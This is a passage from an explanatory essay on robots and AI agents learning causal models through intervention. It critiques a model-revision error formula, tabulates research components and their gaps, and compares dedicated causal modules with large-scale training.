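error = d(actual result, reconstructed result) + λ × d(inferred influence, influence re-inferred from the imagined result)

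where d is a distance and λ sets the weight of the second part.

As it stands, this formula can miss a serious mistake. Suppose the robot believes that each unit of push moves the branch by only 1 centimetre. It then infers that the wind contributed 4 centimetres, and its reconstruction is 1 + 4 = 5, which matches what happened. It imagines that without the push the branch would have moved 4 centimetres, and again infers a wind of 4 from that imagined result. Both parts of the error are 0 because the robot, like Sofia in the earlier dialogue, can explain away every result, so it has no reason to correct its model.

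The mistake becomes visible over many trials. If the robot decides at random when to push, its wrong model implies that the wind blows 2 centimetres harder whenever the robot pushes, which would be a strange coincidence. Yu and Inamura's model already includes a probability distribution for outside influences, so they could add a penalty for such coincidences.

They also want the agent to revise the structure of its model, and criticise other approaches for adjusting only the numbers inside a fixed structure. Yet the only update they spell out adjusts the model's existing parameters in small steps. They don't explain how an agent whose model of the dispenser had no chute would add the missing variable. They also treat whatever action the agent takes as do(a), so their design needs an intervention model before a robot could use it to reason about branches. Finally, they leave open how to experiment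 safely, which is a practical problem for a robot that learns by changing things.

### What exists so far

| Component | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Variables from images (BISCUIT) | Demonstrated in simulation | Weak predictions in Mercier's kitchen |
| Links between variables (strong disentanglement) | Demonstrated in simulation | Designers often supply the variables |
| Detecting influence (Seitzer and colleagues) | Demonstrated on simulated robot arms | Only direct effects within one step |
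| Separating self-caused change (Wilkins and Stathis) | Demonstrated in three simulated environments | Only the next observation |
| Empowerment as a route to causal models (Yiu and colleagues) | Some support from experiments with people | No formal link between the two |
| Intervention model (Goyal and Bengio) | Proposed | No demonstration with a robot's motor commands |
| Surgical skills (Cohen) | Defined mathematically, with one attempt by Mercier | No reliable way to find them |
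| Intervening after watching (Lansdell) | Demonstrated in a small grid | No test of seeing against doing |
| Revising the causal model (Yu and Inamura) | Proposed | No experiments |

The demonstrated parts don't yet work together. Seitzer and colleagues' score requires variables that BISCUIT might supply, but BISCUIT's errors would then affect the score, as they affected Causalforge.

### Dedicated parts or large-scale training

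A sceptic would say that nobody needs to design these components, because a large enough network with varied enough training will develop whatever it needs. Lansdell's result supports this view, since the network had no part reserved for variables or interventions. So do the theorems on robust agents, which imply that an agent that can adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model. The most impressive evidence is how well GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, planned in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

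Yiu and colleagues are more skeptical of language models. They write that the models' causal abilities are very limited and depend on text and pictures produced by people who build causal models. The studies they cite for the first point date from 2021 to 2024, and the recent results on games and blicket tasks have made it out of date. The second point may be right, but it concerns where an ability came from, and an agent that learned from human writing to treat its actions as interventions would still do so.

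The best argument for dedicated parts is that robots gather experience slowly. Lansdell's network needed 200,000 trials to master a room of 25 squares, while Seitzer and colleagues' simulated arm, with all their improvements combined, reached a success rate of up to 95 per cent in 3,000 episodes. These tasks are too different to compare directly, but Seitzer and colleagues also tested the same learning algorithm with and without the influence score, and it needed much less experience with the score. Robots trained on large collections of demonstrations also still learn to rely on shortcuts such as the colour of a wall, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not fix this.

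Dedicated parts also make an agent easier to check. If a robot has an explicit intervention model, an engineer can look up which variable the robot treats a movement as setting. With a large network, researchers first have to find where the network represents this, if it does at all. In a modular agent, however, an error in one part spreads to the rest, and the successes so far have relied on designers to supply the variables, the do-nothing action or the skills.

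The two approaches can be combined. Engineers could use the influence score as a reward while training a large network, then discard the score. They could also train a network on the comparison with doing nothing, without building a separate causal model. These additions are likely to matter most for robots, because a robot arm provides only joints to control. Games and software tools already provide controls that each change one thing, and general training has achieved a lot with those.
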